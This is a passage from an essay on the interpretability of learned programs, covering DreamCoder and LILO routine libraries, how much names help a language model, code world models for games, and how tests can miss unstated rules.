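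The five-call version is much easier to read if the reader already knows what each routine does. But the routine for the *n*th largest number is four layers deep in the library, and DreamCoder doesn't name the routines it invents. Ellis and colleagues, who are experts in this kind of code, describe the programs as interpretable. Their main evidence is that they inspected the routines and recognised what each one did, such as drawing polygons or spirals. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) object that DreamCoder's libraries aren't necessarily interpretable, because readers must know both the subject and the lambda calculus, DreamCoder's notation for functions.

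An invented routine may also be narrower than the concept it resembles. DreamCoder prefers routines that make the library and the solutions as short as possible overall. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, give the example of a program that draws a hexagon with sides of length 3:

```
(for ∞ (move_pen (* unit_line 3) (/ 2π 6)))
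```

It contains nine symbols, not counting brackets. Suppose ten training pictures show polygons with different numbers of sides, all of length 3. Written out in full, the ten programs that draw them take 90 symbols. A routine that takes only the number of sides needs about 9 symbols for its definition and 2 for each use, or 29 in total. A more general routine that also takes the length needs 39. The system will therefore tend to learn the narrower routine. A person who saw that routine draw the ten polygons would probably call it "polygon", even though it can't draw polygons with longer sides.

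### Using words to choose the routines

Wong and colleagues tried to fix this by giving DreamCoder descriptions of the training problems, such as "large six gon". Their version learns which words tend to go with which routines. It then uses the words to guide its search and favours routines that correspond to individual words. If "gon" appears in the descriptions of many different polygons, the system is more likely to adopt a general polygon routine.

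With the descriptions, the system solved 54.6% of new text-editing problems, compared with 33.4% for DreamCoder. Average scores rose from 42.6% to 82.0% for drawings and from 73.9% to 95.9% for questions about scenes. Part of the improvement came from the library itself. In a simple search without descriptions or a neural network, the system's best library solved 62.2% of the drawing problems, compared with 41.4% for DreamCoder's best library.

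Most of these descriptions came from templates, so they used words very consistently. When people wrote the descriptions, the best score for drawings was 58.6%, compared with 98.2% for the best run with templates. People use several words for the same thing, which makes it harder to match words to routines. The scores also measure how well the system solves problems, not whether a person who knows the word "gon" can tell what the routine does.

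### What names were worth to a language model

In LILO, a program finds repeated code fragments and gives them labels such as fn_42. A separate language model then receives each fragment with examples of its use and writes a name and a short description. For instance, it gave the name "vowel_regex" to a routine that matches a, e, i, o or u. That name is easy to check because the code is only five letters long.

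Grand and colleagues also measured how much the names helped. They asked a language model to solve new problems with no library, with a library of unnamed routines, and with the named version. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Problems | No library | Unnamed routines | Named routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 76.1% | 53.2% | 62.9% |
| Scenes | 88.7% | 85.8% | 88.0% |
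| Drawings | 32.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The unnamed routines made the language model worse at all three kinds of problem. Naming them recovered about two fifths of the loss in text editing and none of it in drawing. The gain for scenes is too small to be informative, since scores for both kinds of library varied by eight or more points between runs. Even with names, the language model did no better with the library than without it. The library became useful, mainly for drawings, once LILO also ran a systematic search that doesn't depend on names. With that search, LILO solved 49.0% of the drawing problems, compared with 37.8% for the language model and search without a library.

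This is the most direct measurement of what names add to learned code, but the reader was a language model, and names might help a person more or less than they help a model. The result fits with the equation-finding experiment, where hiding the variables' names also hurt a language model's performance badly.

Some of the names and descriptions were also poor. The language model named two polygon-drawing routines for their repeated moves and turns, without mentioning polygons. It names routines one after another, with its earlier output as part of the input, which keeps the vocabulary consistent but can spread mistakes. For example, one statement was correct for the first drawing routine, but a similar one was ambiguous for a second and false for a third.

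Such errors could matter more in a deeper library. Suppose, for illustration, that each name has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a routine relies on a chain of four named routines, the chance that all four names are right is 0.95⁴, or 81%. For a chain of 20, it is 36%.

A name can also fit the training examples but not other text. LILO defines a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel. This definition works for the plain words in its text-editing problems, but elsewhere it would presumably also count digits and spaces as consonants.

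### Rules of a game, written as code

Language models can now write whole programs, including programs that simulate a small world. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model the rules of a game and records of a few random games, and asked it to write a simulator in Python. An ordinary search program then used the simulator to choose moves. This player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. Four of the games were new, so the language model couldn't have memorised them.

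Each of these programs covers one game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses a similar format with five required functions. They give the starting position, the legal moves, the result of a move, whether the game is over and who has won. Games with hidden information, such as poker, need three more functions.

Unlike in LILO, researchers fix the names of the required functions in advance and then test whether the code matches them. If a function called "legal_actions" returns an illegal move, the test fails and the language model has to correct the code. Lehrach and colleagues generate such tests automatically from the recorded games. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly checks code for 30 games against properties of the games. The tests check what the code does, so they would still pass if every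 comment were false. Checking the comments would require an experiment in which somebody predicts what the code will do from the names and comments alone.

When part of the game is hidden, it can be hard to test whether even the required functions match their names. In their most difficult setting, Lehrach and colleagues never show the system the other players' cards. The main test then checks whether the hidden events the program infers would produce what the player saw, so a program could pass even if its variable "opponent_card" held the wrong card.

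Aguilar Martín had a language model write a program for a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the position from the players. When the prompt left out the hiding rule, the program still passed every test of how moves change the board. But two of its functions, which had sensible names and ran without trouble, were usually wrong: the one for what a player can see was right in 2% of cases, and the one for working out the hidden position was right in 18%.

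### A missing rule

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, says that a world model written as code can be "inspected, replayed, and verified independently". Inspection and replay are advantages, but verification depends on which situations the tests cover.

Aguilar Martín added a tie-breaking rule to a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass every test based on random games, and it matched the true game in at least 98% of the positions that came up in its planning. It still won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a player with the full rules.

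The chance that *N* random games all miss the rule is (1 − 0.025)ᴺ, which is 78% for 10 games and 8% for 100. More tests would catch this rule, but almost any practical number of them would miss a rule that decides one random game in a million. Testing on games between good players is more efficient, because good players seek out the situations that matter.

The language models correctly encoded the rules stated in the prompt but didn't work out the missing rule from examples, even when Aguilar Martín chose examples that showed it. Models newer than the GPT-5.4 family may do better. But the result suggests that these programs are readable partly because a person had already written the rules in English, so the language model was mostly translating.

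The missing rule is as hard to find by reading the incomplete program as by testing it. Every line can be clear and correct, and only someone who already knows the rule will notice the omission.

### How far readable code has scaled

The Probabilistic Computation Project wants to scale up probabilistic programming much as others have scaled up neural networks. Under its June 2026 plan, engineers will write part of the code, the system will learn part from data, and software will generate part from natural language (ProbComp, 2026). The project hopes this will lead to general AI that can report what it doesn't know and that people can debug and test in pieces. It says its tools already match the speed of expert handwritten code with about a twentieth as many lines.

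Shorter code would help, but a factor of 20 is small compared with the size of the problem. The sceptics objected that a model of everyday knowledge might be a billion times more complicated than the one for handwriting. If such a model took a billion lines of ordinary code, a twentieth of that would still be 50 million lines, far more than one person could read. The plan gives figures for code length and expected power use, but none for how well people understand the code.

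The successes so far are small. They include single characters, time series of up to about a thousand points, libraries of about 20 routines, and simulators for one game at a time. DreamCoder also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and identities, after learning routines such as the inner product of two vectors. That is impressive, but physics is unusually easy to compress into a few reusable ideas. Ellis and colleagues write that extending the approach to common sense and language will take "much more innovation".

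Computing resources have become less of an obstacle to writing the programs. DreamCoder needed about a year of total processor time to learn the basics of list programming from 20 exercises. The language models in Aguilar Martín's experiments cost about two dollars in all. Generating large amounts of code is therefore realistic, but the evidence that people can understand learned programs still comes from small ones, read mostly by the researchers who built the system.

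People can use a large program without reading all of it, just as programmers use libraries they have never read. But each routine's name and description must be accurate, and someone must be able to check that without reading all the code the routine calls. Hand-designed parts like those for time series meet these conditions, but LILO's routines don't always, even in a small library.

Another way to avoid a huge program is to write a small one for each question. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) has language models do this for everyday situations. A reader could check such a program in minutes. But the general knowledge stays inside the language model, which determines what each program includes. If it leaves out an important cause, a reader can't tell from the program alone that anything is missing.

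*Code World Model* (2026) splits the work between a coding agent, which keeps the state of a simulated world in a program, and a neural network, which turns that state into video. People can read the program to find out where an object is, but not why it looks the way it does. This may be a reasonable compromise if the program contains all the important facts. As with the bird classifiers, somebody would have to check that the neural network isn't adding facts that aren't in the program.
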